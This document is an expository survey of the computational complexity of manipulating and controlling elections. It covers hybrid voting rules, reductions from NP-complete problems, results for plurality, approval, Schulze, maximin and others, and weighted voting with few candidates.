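An attacker has to find a successful manipulation, and *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton, 2012) shows that this can be hard even when it is easy to tell whether one exists. The result assumes that some problem in both NP and coNP lies outside P, which is true if factoring large whole numbers is hard. Under that assumption, an older theorem gives a set of satisfiable formulas whose members a program can quickly recognise, although no fast program finds a satisfying assignment for every one of them.

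In one such rule, the last bits of the candidates' names encode a formula. If it belongs to a certain collection of formulas, all of which have satisfying assignments, officials read each ballot as an assignment of true and false, and the top choice of every voter whose assignment satisfies the formula wins. Otherwise, nobody wins. A manipulator can quickly tell whether p can win, because any formula in the collection can be satisfied by a ballot that ranks p first. But to write that ballot, the manipulator has to find a satisfying assignment.

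Hemaspaandra and colleagues also proved that this cannot happen with control by adding voters, under any rule. Suppose the chair has a fast method for deciding whether success is possible. The chair goes through the pool one ballot at a time and checks whether success would still be possible after registering that ballot and lowering k by one. If so, the chair registers it, and otherwise discards it. With 40 ballots in the pool, the chair needs at most 41 checks to find a complete plan. A manipulator cannot build a ballot step by step in this way, because the yes-or-no question about manipulation allows only finished or blank ballots, and there are too many finished ballots to try.

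If the chair can decide in polynomial time whether adding voters can succeed, the chair can always find the right voters to add in polynomial time too. But a polynomial-time test for whether manipulation can succeed does not necessarily give the manipulator a polynomial-time way to find votes that work.

### Combining resistances: hybrid elections

The rules above make one attack hard and another easy. In *Hybrid Elections Broaden Complexity-Theoretic Resistance to Control*, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2008) wanted a rule that makes every standard type of control hard. They listed twenty types, ten constructive and ten destructive, and no known rule resisted them all. They set out to show that a rule with quickly computable winners can do so, although the many impossibility theorems in social choice theory could lead one to suspect otherwise.

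Their method combines several existing rules into one. Number the rules from 0 to k − 1, and read each candidate's name as a whole number. If all the numbers leave the same remainder i when divided by k, officials apply rule i. If the remainders differ, they apply the last rule, k − 1. With three rules, an election between candidates 4, 7 and 10 uses rule 1, because each number leaves remainder 1. If candidate 5 joins, the remainders differ, so the last rule, rule 2, applies.

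The hybrid resists every type of control that at least one of its components resists. Suppose that rule 1 is Condorcet's rule, under which control by adding voters is NP-hard. In any instance of that problem, we can rename each candidate c as 3c + 1. All the new names leave remainder 1 when divided by 3, so the hybrid applies Condorcet's rule. A fast method for controlling the hybrid by adding voters would therefore work for Condorcet elections too. The same argument covers candidate control, because the candidates still share a remainder after the chair deletes or partitions them, and the reduction gives the same remainder to any spoilers the chair may add.

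The hybrid uses every candidate's name to select the rule. Hemaspaandra and colleagues considered using only the alphabetically smallest name, but a chair could then switch rules by deleting that candidate.

Plurality and Condorcet's rule together cover all ten constructive types. Plurality also covers seven of the ten destructive types, which leaves adding voters, deleting voters, and partitioning voters when tied first-round winners drop out. Hemaspaandra and colleagues designed a new rule for these three. Each ballot gives one point to each of its top four candidates. A candidate ranked first by more than half the voters wins, unless every other candidate has exactly one point.

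The odd exception builds exact cover by 3-sets into the count. Take the six subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 from the earlier example:

{1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9}, {9, 10, 11}, {10, 11, 12}.

For each subset, one voter ranks a candidate d first, then the subset's three members, then the other numbers. The chair wants to stop d from winning and may delete up to two voters. Since every voter ranks d first, d wins unless each number has exactly one point. If the chair deletes the voters for {3, 4, 5} and {9, 10, 11}, the other four subsets cover each number exactly once, so d loses. If the chair deletes fewer than two voters, the remaining ballots give the twelve numbers at least fifteen points, so some number has more than one. The chair can therefore succeed exactly when four of the subsets form an exact cover.

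A hybrid of plurality, Condorcet's rule and this third rule resists all twenty types of control. Hemaspaandra and colleagues add that the same method works for 22 types when the list includes adding candidates up to a limit.

Easiness carries over to the hybrid less reliably. If the chair can quickly work out which voters to add or delete under every component, the chair can also do so under the hybrid, because changing the voters never changes which component applies. But unless P = NP, some rules are each vulnerable to control by deleting candidates while their hybrid is not. The chair can change which component applies by deleting the candidates whose remainders differ from the others', and the fast methods for the separate components do not account for this.

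The renaming argument also works for manipulation, although the hybrid paper is about control. Combine Condorcet's rule with the three-ballot rule from the bribery paper. The three-ballot rule uses only the alphabetical order of the names, and renaming c as 2c or 2c + 1 preserves that order. Manipulators add ballots but no candidates, so they cannot change which component applies. Under this hybrid, both manipulation and control by adding voters are NP-complete. All four combinations of easy and hard therefore occur:

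| | Control by adding voters in P | Control by adding voters NP-complete |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation in P | plurality | Condorcet's rule, the formula rule |
| Manipulation NP-complete | the three-ballot rule | the hybrid of Condorcet's rule and the three-ballot rule |

### What the constructions prove

Unless P = NP, there are some voting rules with quickly computable winners under which manipulation does not reduce to control by adding voters. The three-ballot rule is one, because such a reduction would put an NP-complete problem in P. By the same reasoning, either Condorcet's rule or the formula rule shows that control does not reduce to manipulation in general, unless P = NP.

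This result rules out both a single reduction that works for all rules and a reduction designed specially for the three-ballot rule. It requires P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, manipulation would reduce to any problem that has at least one yes-instance and one no-instance, because the reduction could solve the manipulation instance in polynomial time and output a fixed instance with the same answer.

The three-ballot rule does not refute the claim that manipulation reduces to bribery under every scoring rule, because it gives no points by position and so is not a scoring rule. *Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules* (2016) shows that manipulation reduces both to bribery and to control by deleting voters under every pure scoring rule, meaning one whose list of points for m + 1 candidates comes from inserting one number into the list for m. So unless P = NP, no pure scoring rule has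 NP-complete manipulation and easy bribery.

### The objection that such rules are artificial

Faliszewski and colleagues say that the three-ballot rule is not natural, Fitzsimmons and colleagues call their own constructions artificial, and *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control* (2010) describes the rules that resist every type of control as highly unnatural. The three-ballot rule elects everybody or nobody, so it can't choose between candidates, and a voter who wants to help p has no reason to rank p highly. A critic can fairly say that the difficulty comes from a puzzle built into the rule and reveals nothing about voting.

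An artificial voting rule that makes manipulation hard but voter control easy is enough to disprove the claim that hardness of manipulation always brings hardness of voter control, because that claim covers every rule. Whether it also disproves the narrower claim that this holds for reasonable rules depends on how "reasonable" is defined. Once there is a definition, anyone can check whether the artificial rule meets it.

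Excluding these constructions while keeping the familiar rules takes a stronger condition than neutrality, the standard requirement that exchanging candidates' names exchanges their results in the same way. The three-ballot rule violates neutrality because the order of the names determines what a ballot encodes. But a hybrid of neutral rules is neutral, since exchanging names within an election leaves the set of names unchanged, so the same component rule applies. The stronger condition is that replacing a name with an entirely new one never matters. Hybrids can violate it because a new name could change which rule decides the election.

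Conditions on voting rules can also lead to positive theorems. Fitzsimmons and colleagues use one called unique-WARP, a version of the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this condition, a candidate who is the only winner among some set of candidates is also the only winner in every smaller set that includes them. Approval voting and Condorcet's rule both meet it. Consider a chair who splits the candidates into two groups whose winners meet in a run-off, with tied winners dropping out. Under any rule with this property, if some split makes a candidate p win, then so does the split with p alone in one group and everyone else in the other. The chair therefore needs to test only one split instead of exponentially many.

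A referee of the hybrid paper raised a different complaint, that almost every random set of names has mixed remainders, so the last rule on the list would decide nearly every election. With three components and ten randomly named candidates, all the remainders agree only about once in 19,683 elections. Hemaspaandra and colleagues replied that they built the hybrid to refute a possible impossibility theorem and did not intend it for real elections. They added that a fair test would first pick a component at random and then name the candidates to match, so that mixed remainders would never occur. The first reply is enough for the question they asked. The second would not reassure an organisation that wanted to use a hybrid for protection, because its candidates would already have names.

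Hemaspaandra and colleagues report that their artificial hybrid prompted them to look, with Faliszewski, for a natural rule that resists all constructive control, and they found one in a version of Copeland's rule. *Copeland Voting Fully Resists Constructive Control* (2007) then describes a hybrid of Copeland's rule and plurality that resists every type of control studied up to then, constructive and destructive. Both components are natural, so the specially designed third rule is no longer needed, and only the switch between the two is artificial.

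Single natural rules have come close to the same result. In fallback voting, each voter approves some candidates and ranks the ones they approve. *Control Complexity in Bucklin and Fallback Voting* (2011) reports that this rule resists 20 of the 22 standard types of control, and that the two exceptions are destructive. Normalized range voting, in which voters score the candidates and officials rescale each ballot to give it the greatest possible effect, resists the same 20. *Manipulation and Control Complexity of Schulze Voting* (2012) notes that nobody had yet found a natural rule that resists all 22. The hybrid had already shown that no general theorem prevents such a rule.

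## Do separations occur in rules that people use?

Under plurality, Condorcet's rule and approval voting, manipulation is in P while some type of control is NP-complete. These rules were not designed to produce a separation, so separations also occur outside artificial examples. Under some rules manipulation is instead harder than some type of control, but there are fewer such examples, and they depend on how many manipulators there are and on what the chair may change. In all the results below, every ballot counts once and the number of candidates may grow with the input. Some of the results change if votes are weighted or there are few candidates.

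### Plurality, Condorcet and approval

Manipulators don't need to search for their best votes under any of these three rules. They rank p first under plurality and Condorcet's rule, and approve only p under approval voting.

The results for control are less uniform. Bartholdi and colleagues had settled the constructive cases for plurality and Condorcet's rule. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) added approval voting and the destructive cases. In the table below, a cell with two words gives the result first for a chair who wants p to win alone, then for a chair who wants to prevent that. A single word applies to both.

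| Control by | Plurality | Condorcet | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding candidates | resistant | immune / vulnerable | immune / vulnerable |
| Deleting candidates | resistant | vulnerable / immune | vulnerable / immune |
| Partition of candidates, tied winners drop out | resistant | vulnerable / immune | vulnerable / immune |
| Partition of candidates, tied winners advance | resistant | vulnerable / immune | immune |
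| Adding voters | vulnerable | resistant / vulnerable | resistant / vulnerable |
| Deleting voters | vulnerable | resistant / vulnerable | resistant / vulnerable |
| Partition of voters, tied winners drop out | vulnerable | resistant / vulnerable | resistant / vulnerable |
| Partition of voters, tied winners advance | resistant | resistant / vulnerable | resistant / vulnerable |

Approval voting behaves almost exactly like Condorcet's rule. Adding a candidate doesn't change anyone else's approvals, so a spoiler can't help a candidate p win. A chair who can delete candidates removes every rival with at least as many approvals as p, then checks whether the number of deletions is within the limit.

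Not every proof behind such a table has been correct. In March 2026, Hemaspaandra and colleagues corrected their algorithm for destructive control of approval voting by partition of voters when tied winners advance. The original algorithm failed on some elections in which the chair could succeed, including one with only seven voters. The corrected algorithm still runs in polynomial time, so the table entry does not change.

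### Why adding voters is hard under approval voting

The proof for approval voting is short enough to give in full. It reduces exact cover by 3-sets, here with 3t elements to be covered by t subsets, to control by adding voters. Assume that t is at least 2, since the case t = 1 is trivial. The reduction builds this election:

- The candidates are p and the 3t elements.
- There are t − 1 registered voters, who each approve all the elements and disapprove of p.
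- For each subset there is one unregistered voter, who approves p and the three elements in the subset.
- The chair may add at most t voters.

If t subsets form an exact cover, the chair adds the matching voters. Candidate p then has t approvals. Each element candidate also has t, with t − 1 from the registered voters and one from the added voters. All the candidates tie, so p is a winner.

For the other direction, suppose the chair can make p a winner by adding j voters, where j is at most t. The chair must add at least one voter, because otherwise p would have no approvals and every element would have at least one. Some element therefore gains an approval, which brings it to t or more. Since p has only j approvals, j must equal t. No element can then have more than t approvals, so each gains at most one. The t added voters give 3t approvals in total, and there are 3t elements, so each element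 gains exactly one and the subsets of the added voters form an exact cover.

The chair therefore succeeds exactly when an exact cover exists, so control by adding voters is NP-complete under approval voting.

For t = 2, take the elements 1 to 6 and the subsets {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {1, 4, 5}. One registered voter approves all six elements, and the chair may add two of the three unregistered voters.

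| Voters added | Approvals for p | Most approvals for any element | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | p loses |
| any one voter | 1 | 2 | p loses |
| {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} | 2 | 2 | p ties for first and wins |
| {1, 2, 3} and {1, 4, 5} | 2 | 3, for element 1 | p loses |
| {4, 5, 6} and {1, 4, 5} | 2 | 3, for elements 4 and 5 | p loses |

Hemaspaandra and colleagues require p to win alone, so they use t − 2 registered voters, which leaves every element one approval behind p. Their reduction for deleting voters uses the same problem. All candidates start with the same number of approvals, and one voter per subset approves only that subset's elements. The chair may delete t voters and must take at least one approval from every element, which is possible only if the deleted voters' t subsets do not overlap.

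A manipulator facing the registered voter in the example can approve only p, without solving such a puzzle. This gives p one approval, which ties p with all six elements. No other ballot could do better, because approving a rival can only hurt p. The chair has to add two voters to reach a tie, because every available ballot that approves p also approves three rivals.

The number three matters because the chair's task would be easy if each available ballot approved p and at most two rivals. The rivals can be drawn as points and each ballot as a line between the two rivals it approves. The chair then has to choose enough lines without letting too many meet at any point, and fast matching algorithms solve that problem.

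A chair who adds voters only to stop a candidate c from winning has an easier task than one who wants to make a candidate p win. One successful rival is enough to stop c, so the chair can consider the rivals one at a time. For each rival d, the chair counts how far c leads d and how many unregistered voters approve d but not c. Adding these voters closes the gap if there are enough of them and the limit on added voters allows it. To make p win, the chair has to stop every rival at once with the same few voters.

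### Why candidate control is hard under plurality

Under plurality, the chair can solve the problem of adding voters by counting first places, but added candidates can take first places from those already running. Hemaspaandra and colleagues prove that candidate control is hard by a reduction from Hitting Set, another NP-complete problem. Given m items, n subsets of those items and a limit h, the problem is to decide whether some choice of at most h items includes a member of every subset.

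In the election they construct, p and a strong rival c are already standing, and the items are spoilers whom the chair may add in any number. Take the items 1, 2 and 3, the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, and h = 1. The voters are as follows:

- 16 voters rank c first and p second.
- 13 voters rank p first and c second.
- 4 voters rank 1, 2 and then c at the top, and another 4 rank 2, 3 and then c.
- For each item, 2 voters rank that item first and p second.

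If a ballot's top choice is not standing, the vote goes to the highest-ranked candidate who is.

| Spoilers added | First places for c | First places for p |
|---|---|---|
| none | 24 | 19 |
| only 1, or only 3 | 20 | 17 |
| only 2 | 16 | 17 |
| any two | 16 | 15 |
| all three | 16 | 13 |

The chair can make p win only by adding item 2, the only item in both subsets. The spoilers never come close to winning.

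In general, 2n(h + 1) + 2(m − h) + 4 voters rank c first, 2n(h + 1) + 5 rank p first, and each subset has 2(h + 1) voters who rank its items above c. Suppose the chair adds s spoilers and misses ℓ of the subsets. Each missed subset leaves 2(h + 1) first places with c, and each spoiler takes two from p. Comparing the totals shows that p beats c exactly when

(h + 1)ℓ + s ≤ h.

If ℓ were 1 or more, the left side would already exceed h. So the chair must hit every subset with at most h spoilers.

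The chair cannot evaluate the spoilers separately, because once item 2 is standing, adding item 1 takes no more votes from c but still takes two from p.

The same construction explains the last row of the first table, in which plurality becomes resistant to control by partition of voters. If tied winners drop out, each group of voters sends at most one candidate to the final, so the chair can try every pair of finalists. If tied winners advance, the chair can form a small group with one first place for p and one for each spoiler the chair wants. These candidates all tie and advance, while the other group sends c. The chair therefore again faces the hard problem of choosing spoilers. Bartholdi and colleagues had found this type of control easy for plurality, but they required the chair to avoid ties in the first round.

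### Schulze's rule and ranked pairs

Under the three rules above, a manipulator can ignore the order of the candidates below p, or has no order to choose. Under Schulze's rule, that order can decide whether the manipulation works. In an example from *Manipulation and Control Complexity of Schulze Voting*, by Curtis Menton and Preetjot Singh, three voters rank a > b > c, three rank b > c > a and two rank c > a > b. Candidate a leads b by 2 votes, b leads c by 4, and c leads a by 2. Candidates a and b win. Candidate c loses because the strongest chain from b to c has strength 4, while the strongest chain from c to b, which goes through a, has strength 2.

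Now suppose one manipulator joins who wants c to win. The ballot c > a > b makes all three leads equal to 3, so all three candidates win. The ballot c > b > a also puts c first, but it cuts a's lead over b to 1. The chain from c to b then has strength 1, while the chain from b to c has strength 3, so c loses.

Menton and Singh explain why the single-manipulator problem, which Parkes and Xia had solved, has a simple test. One ballot can weaken a rival's chain to p by one and strengthen p's chain back by one, so p can tie for first if and only if no rival's chain is more than two stronger than p's. With two or more manipulators, this kind of comparison no longer determines whether p can tie for first.

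Gaspers, Kalinowski and colleagues (2013), in *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule*, proved that the problem stays in P for any number of manipulators. Their main step shows that if the manipulators can make p a winner at all, they can do it by casting identical ballots. Start from any set of ballots that works, and draw a tree of strongest chains from p to all the other candidates. Then write one new ballot with two properties:

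1. Along every chain in the tree, each candidate appears below the one before.
2. Candidates with stronger chains back to p never appear below candidates with weaker ones.

If all the manipulators switch to this ballot, none of the chains from p in the tree gets weaker, and no rival's strongest chain to p gets stronger, so p still wins. This reduces the search from many ballots to one. The algorithm then works out conditions that any winning ballot must meet, and either finds a contradiction or constructs the ballot.

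If p must be the only winner, the manipulators may need to cast different ballots. Menton and Singh describe a case in which two manipulators must rank one pair of candidates in opposite orders so that their votes on that pair cancel out. Gaspers and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for this version too. The problem remains in P even when ballots have different weights, according to *A Note on the Complexity of Manipulating Weighted Schulze Voting* (2018).

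Control under Schulze's rule is much harder. In *Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections*, Maushagen, Niclaus and colleagues (2024) list constructive control as NP-complete whether it is done by adding candidates, deleting candidates, adding voters or deleting voters. Bribery is also NP-complete. Menton and Singh had already shown that the rule resists constructive control by partition of candidates and of voters.

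The proof for deleting candidates had a flaw. Maushagen and colleagues found a satisfiable two-clause formula that the original reduction turned into an election the chair could not win. They repaired the reduction, and Menton and Singh accepted the correction.

The repaired version starts from 3-SAT and lets the chair delete as many candidates as there are clauses. Each clause has a group of rivals too numerous to delete. These rivals reach p by a chain of strength 4 through three candidates, one for each term of the clause. The chain from p back to the rivals has strength only 2, so the chair must delete one of the three candidates to break the stronger chain. Deleting a candidate represents making its term true.

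Another group of rivals makes contradictory choices fail. For every pair of contradictory terms, such as x and not-x, p can reach some of these rivals with sufficient strength only through one or the other of the two corresponding candidates. If the chair deletes both, p loses to these rivals. So the chair can succeed only by choosing a true term in every clause without contradiction, which means satisfying the formula.

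Some destructive problems are easier. When tied winners advance, the chair can stop p by partition of candidates if some rival beats p head-to-head, by putting the two in a group of their own. Maushagen and colleagues also proved that destructive control by deleting candidates is in P when the aim is to keep the candidate from winning, even as a tied winner. They left destructive control by adding candidates open.

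The separation does not occur under ranked pairs. Manipulation is NP-complete even for one manipulator, and so is every constructive and destructive case of control by adding or deleting candidates or voters. These results assume a fixed order for breaking ties between equally strong pairwise victories. The original version of ranked pairs considers every way of breaking these ties, which makes even finding the winners NP-complete, so that version would fall outside the comparison.

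Schulze's rule and ranked pairs therefore differ mainly in manipulation. Under both, a chair has no easy way to make p win by adding or deleting candidates or voters. Gaspers and colleagues consider it a potential shortcoming of Schulze's rule that the manipulation problem is easy to solve, but they also point out a use for this. While ballots are still coming in, officials can treat the missing voters as manipulators, compute whether they could still change the result, and declare the winner early if they could not.

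### Rules with hard manipulation and easy candidate control

Maximin gives a separation in the opposite direction. For each candidate, it counts the voters who prefer that candidate to each rival in turn. The smallest of these counts is the candidate's score, and the candidate with the highest score wins.

Suppose two voters rank p > b > a, three rank b > a > p and two rank a > p > b. Four voters prefer p to b, but only two prefer p to a, so p scores 2. Candidate a also scores 2, and b wins with 3. If the chair deletes a, p beats b 4–3 and wins.

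Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2010), in *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections*, showed that a chair can always plan such deletions in polynomial time. The chair goes through the possible final scores for p, of which there is at most one per rival. For a target score of k, the chair must first delete every rival to whom fewer than k voters prefer p. The chair then deletes any remaining rival whose score is above k and repeats this step until none is left. (If p has to win alone, rivals who score exactly k must go too.)

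Removing a candidate from a maximin election can raise the other candidates' scores but never lowers them, so a rival whose score is too high now will still have too high a score after further deletions. The procedure therefore deletes only rivals that the chair must remove to win with this target score. If the number of deletions stays within the limit for some target, the chair can win, and otherwise the chair cannot.

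In the example, a target of 4 requires deleting only a. A target of 2 requires deleting b, who scores 3, and then a, whose score has risen to 5, so a chair who may delete only one candidate should aim for 4.

Faliszewski and colleagues report from earlier work that manipulation under maximin is in P for one manipulator and NP-complete for two or more. The greedy procedure from 1989 works for a single manipulator because moving a candidate down the ballot never raises that candidate's maximin score. With two manipulators, the best place for a candidate on one ballot can depend on the other ballot. Control by deleting candidates is easy under maximin, so it differs in complexity from manipulation when there are at least two manipulators.

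The separation does not extend to voter control. Under maximin, choosing which voters to add or delete is NP-hard, even when the chair only wants to stop a candidate from winning. In the proof for adding voters, some of candidate p's rivals represent the elements of a set, and each unregistered voter ranks p above only three of these rivals. Candidate p's score rises only if all of p's worst head-to-head contests improve, so the added voters have to cover every element.

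Control by adding candidates is easy if the chair may add any number of spoilers, but NP-hard if the number is limited. Without a limit, the chair can start with all the spoilers and remove those that keep p from winning. In the reduction for the limited case, p and all the elements start tied, and each spoiler lowers the scores of three elements by one. To make p the only winner, the chair must cover every element with a limited number of spoilers.

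Copeland's rule, which gives candidates one point for each pairwise victory and a fixed fraction of a point for each tie, has a similar separation that depends on the fraction. Faliszewski and colleagues report that manipulation is in P for one manipulator and NP-complete for two or more whenever the fraction is not one half. They also report that if a tie is worth either nothing or a full point, the chair can work out in polynomial time which candidates to add when there is no limit on the number. With a full point for ties, the rule is essentially one that Ramon Llull proposed in the thirteenth century for electing popes and heads of monastic orders. Under all these versions, it is NP-hard to work out which candidates to add when the number is limited, or which to delete.

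Manipulating the single transferable vote is hard even for one voter. *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (2011) lists it among the few rules with this property for unweighted votes. The difficulty comes from the order in which candidates drop out, since a manipulator can sometimes help p most by ranking another candidate first.

Suppose that, under instant-runoff voting, six voters rank p > a > b, five rank a > p > b and four rank b > a > p, and two manipulators want p to win. If both put p first, b is eliminated with 4 votes, which pass to a, and a beats p by 9 to 8. If both put b first, a is eliminated with 5 votes, which pass to p, and p beats b by 11 to 6. With many candidates there are many possible elimination orders, and no fast general method is known for finding a ballot that brings about one that makes p win. This hardness alone does not give a separation, which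 would also require some type of control under the rule to be in P.

The complexity of manipulating Borda also depends on the number of manipulators. *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* proves that manipulation is NP-hard for two manipulators, although the greedy procedure solves it for one. Describing Borda or maximin as simply easy or hard to manipulate would therefore be wrong for some coalitions.

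### Which direction is commoner

The next table lists the constructive results for the seven rules whose manipulation and control can be compared here. "Immune" means that the chair cannot turn a losing p into a sole winner, so the control problem is also in P. The limit on the number of added candidates is part of the input.

| Rule | Manipulation | Adding candidates | Deleting candidates | Adding or deleting voters |
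|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | P | NP-complete | NP-complete | P |
| Condorcet | P | immune | P | NP-complete |
| Approval | P | immune | P | NP-complete |
| Schulze | P | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Ranked pairs, fixed tie-breaking | NP-complete, even for one manipulator | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Copeland, ties not worth half a point | P for one manipulator, NP-complete for two or more | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
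| Maximin | P for one manipulator, NP-complete for two or more | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |

Easy manipulation with hard control is more common than the reverse. It occurs under four of the seven rules for coalitions of any size, and under Copeland and maximin when there is only one manipulator. Hard manipulation with easy control occurs only for coalitions of two or more, under maximin and the two versions of Copeland's rule in which ties are worth nothing or a full point. In these cases, the easy control problem is always a form of candidate control.

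Seven rules are too few to support a general law, and researchers did not pick them at random. They studied Schulze's rule because organisations use it, and Copeland's rule partly because they were looking for resistance to control. But the two directions differ in how widely people use the rules. Plurality and Schulze's rule are widely used, and both are easy to manipulate but hard to control in at least one way. None of the seven rules resembles the three-ballot rule, for which manipulation is NP-complete but control by adding or deleting voters is easy.

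## Weighted votes and few candidates: separations in both directions

The hardness proofs so far for ordinary rules all need a growing number of candidates. If the number of candidates is fixed and every ballot counts once, both attacks are in P under any rule whose winners are quick to compute. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang explain the case of manipulation in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?* Three candidates allow only six rankings, and the result depends only on how many manipulators cast each one. Ten manipulators therefore have 3,003 different ways to vote, and a computer can check them all. With m candidates and n manipulators there are at most (n + 1)^(m!) ways, which is polynomial in n when m is fixed. A chair can also try every option, because unregistered voters with the same ranking are interchangeable.

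Weighting the votes can make these problems hard again, even with few candidates. Weighted voting is common: shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, and most American states cast their Electoral College votes as a block. Under a Swedish system of 1866, the wealthiest members of rural communities had as many as 5,000 votes each. Researchers had studied weighted manipulation and bribery at length, but only two theses had touched on weighted control before *Weighted Electoral Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2015) compared it with manipulation. The paper showed that, with as few as three candidates, manipulation is harder than control under some voting rules and easier under others. It compared manipulation only with voter control, because a chair can try every possible slate when the number of candidates is fixed.

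### The two problems with weights

Manipulation and control by adding voters work as before, except that each ballot has a weight w and counts as w identical ballots. In weighted manipulation, the input lists the manipulators' weights, not just their number. In weighted control by adding voters, the chair may still add at most k voters from the pool, whatever their weights.

In the version with deletion, the chair may remove at most k registered voters. In both versions the limit applies to the number of voters, not their weight, so a shareholder with a million shares counts the same as a shareholder with one. Faliszewski and colleagues defend this because a letter or a phone call costs the same whoever receives it, although they admit that a real campaigner might spend more effort on the largest shareholders. In one of their examples, each research group in a university department votes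 as a block. A department chair who schedules the decisive meeting during one group's main conference deletes a single voter, however many people are in the group.

Nearly all the hardness proofs below start from Partition, the number-splitting problem that is hard only when the numbers are large, so a reduction must represent a large block of votes as one heavy voter. In *Dichotomy for Voting Systems*, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2005) noticed that some earlier proofs listed such blocks vote by vote, which can make the election exponentially longer than the Partition instance. Replacing each block with one heavy voter repairs those proofs. If the weights are small and the number of candidates is fixed, an attacker can tabulate every combination of total weights that the rankings (six for three candidates, m! for m) can reach, and both attacks are in P again.

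### Veto: hard to manipulate, easy to control

Under veto, the candidate with the least total weight of vetoes wins. Conitzer and colleagues proved that weighted manipulation under this rule is NP-complete with only three candidates. Their proof requires the manipulators' preferred candidate, p, to win alone. If p may tie for first, a smaller election is enough for the proof.

Given a list of positive whole numbers with sum 2K, we can construct an election in which one registered voter of weight K vetoes p and each number is the weight of one manipulator. No manipulator gains by vetoing p, so the coalition has a total veto weight of 2K to distribute between a and b. Since p already has a veto weight of K, p is a winner only if a and b each receive at least K, and therefore exactly K. The manipulators can achieve this if and only if the numbers split into two groups with equal sums.

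For the numbers 3, 1, 2 and 2, K is 4. The manipulators with weights 3 and 1 veto a, the other two veto b, and all three candidates tie with a veto weight of 4 each. For the numbers 5, 1, 1 and 1, K is still 4, but if the manipulator with weight 5 vetoes a, the others can put a weight of only 3 on b, and b wins.

The chair also wants enough weight against both a and b, but the voters in the pool have already decided whom to veto. The chair ignores those who veto p and sorts the rest by whether they veto a or b. Within each group, a heavier voter is always at least as useful as a lighter one, so the chair only has to decide how many of the heaviest voters to add from each group.

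Suppose that a registered voter of weight 6 vetoes p, and that the pool contains voters of weights 5, 3 and 1 who veto a and voters of weights 4, 2 and 2 who veto b. The chair needs two voters of each kind, so control succeeds with a limit of four added voters and fails with a limit of three. Adding the heaviest two of each kind puts a weight of 8 against a when 6 would have been enough, but the excess does not harm the chair. Manipulators in the reduction have no such slack, because any excess weight they use against a is weight they need against b.

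The same method works for t-approval with any fixed number of candidates. The chair adds only voters who approve p and groups them by the t − 1 other candidates they approve. With six candidates and 3-approval there are ten kinds of voter, and a chair who may add up to twenty voters has about 30 million combinations to check. That is feasible, but the exponent of the polynomial grows quickly with the number of candidates. Control by deleting voters is also in P. The chair removes the heaviest voters of each kind among those who do not approve p.

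Weights are what make veto hard to manipulate. Walsh (2011) points out that the problem is polynomial when every ballot counts once.

### When the heaviest voters are the wrong ones

Adding the heaviest voters can fail under Borda, as Faliszewski and colleagues show with a small election. One registered voter of weight 1 ranks b > p > a. The pool has two voters who both rank a > p > b, one with weight 2 and one with weight 1.

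| Voters added | Points for a | Points for b | Points for p | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2 | 1 | b |
| weight 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | a, b and p |
| weight 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | a |
| both | 6 | 2 | 4 | a |

Only the lighter voter helps. With each added unit of weight, p gains one point on b but a gains one point on p, so the chair needs enough weight for p to catch b but not so much that a beats p. Under veto, the same ballot would count against b and treat p and a equally, so the chair could add it without risk.

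This example extends to a proof of NP-completeness. Given numbers with sum 2K, let one registered voter of weight K rank b > p > a. For each number, add to the pool an unregistered voter with that weight who ranks a > p > b. If the chair adds voters with total weight L, then b has 2K points, p has K + L and a has 2L. Candidate p scores at least as many points as b only if L is at least K, and at least as many as a only if L is at most K. The chair must therefore find voters whose weights sum to exactly K. The limit on added voters equals the size of the pool, so the difficulty comes entirely from the weights.

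Deleting voters is hard for the same reason. All the voters are now registered, and the chair may delete as many of them as there are numbers. If the chair deletes the voter who ranks b first, at least one voter who ranks a first remains, and a wins alone. So the chair must keep the voter who ranks b first and again leave voters who rank a first with a total weight of exactly K.

Manipulating Borda is NP-complete as well. In a version of the proof that lets p tie, two registered voters of weight K rank a > b > p and b > a > p, which gives a and b 3K points each. The manipulators, whose weights sum to 2K, all put p first and bring p to 4K. Each manipulator must put a or b second, which gives that candidate one point per unit of weight. Since a and b can each gain at most K more points without passing p, the manipulators must split their weight evenly between them.

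### Two classifications of scoring rules

These three-candidate results are instances of two general theorems. Both apply to any scoring rule with a fixed list of points (α₁, ..., αₘ).

- Weighted manipulation is NP-complete if α₂ is greater than αₘ, and in P otherwise.
- Weighted control by adding voters, and by deleting voters, is NP-complete if the list contains three or more distinct values, and in P otherwise.

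Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra proved the theorem on manipulation and called the property that makes a rule hard "diversity of dislike". A rule is easy only if it gives the same points to every candidate below a voter's favourite. The easy rules are therefore plurality, rules equivalent to it such as (5, 2, 2), and the trivial rule under which all candidates always tie.

Their proof extends the idea of splitting weight between a and b to longer lists of values. The last value can be made 0 by subtracting a constant from them all. The election has two kinds of candidate besides p, a and b. Some are so far behind that the manipulators can safely rank them high. The others are so close to p's final score that any of them would overtake p if even one manipulator gave it points, so they must all go in places worth 0. There are just enough of both kinds to leave two places below p on each manipulator's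 ballot for a and b, one worth more than 0 and one worth 0. The manipulators must again divide their weight equally.

*Weighted Electoral Control* proves the theorem on control. For adding voters, the proof generalises the Borda example by giving p a middle value on every ballot in the pool. For deleting voters, the proof must also handle a chair who deletes some of the voters who set up the starting scores. It therefore starts from a version of Partition in which exactly half the numbers must go into each group and no number is very small. A chair who uses even one deletion on a voter who set up the starting scores then removes too little weight from a's supporters, and a stays ahead.

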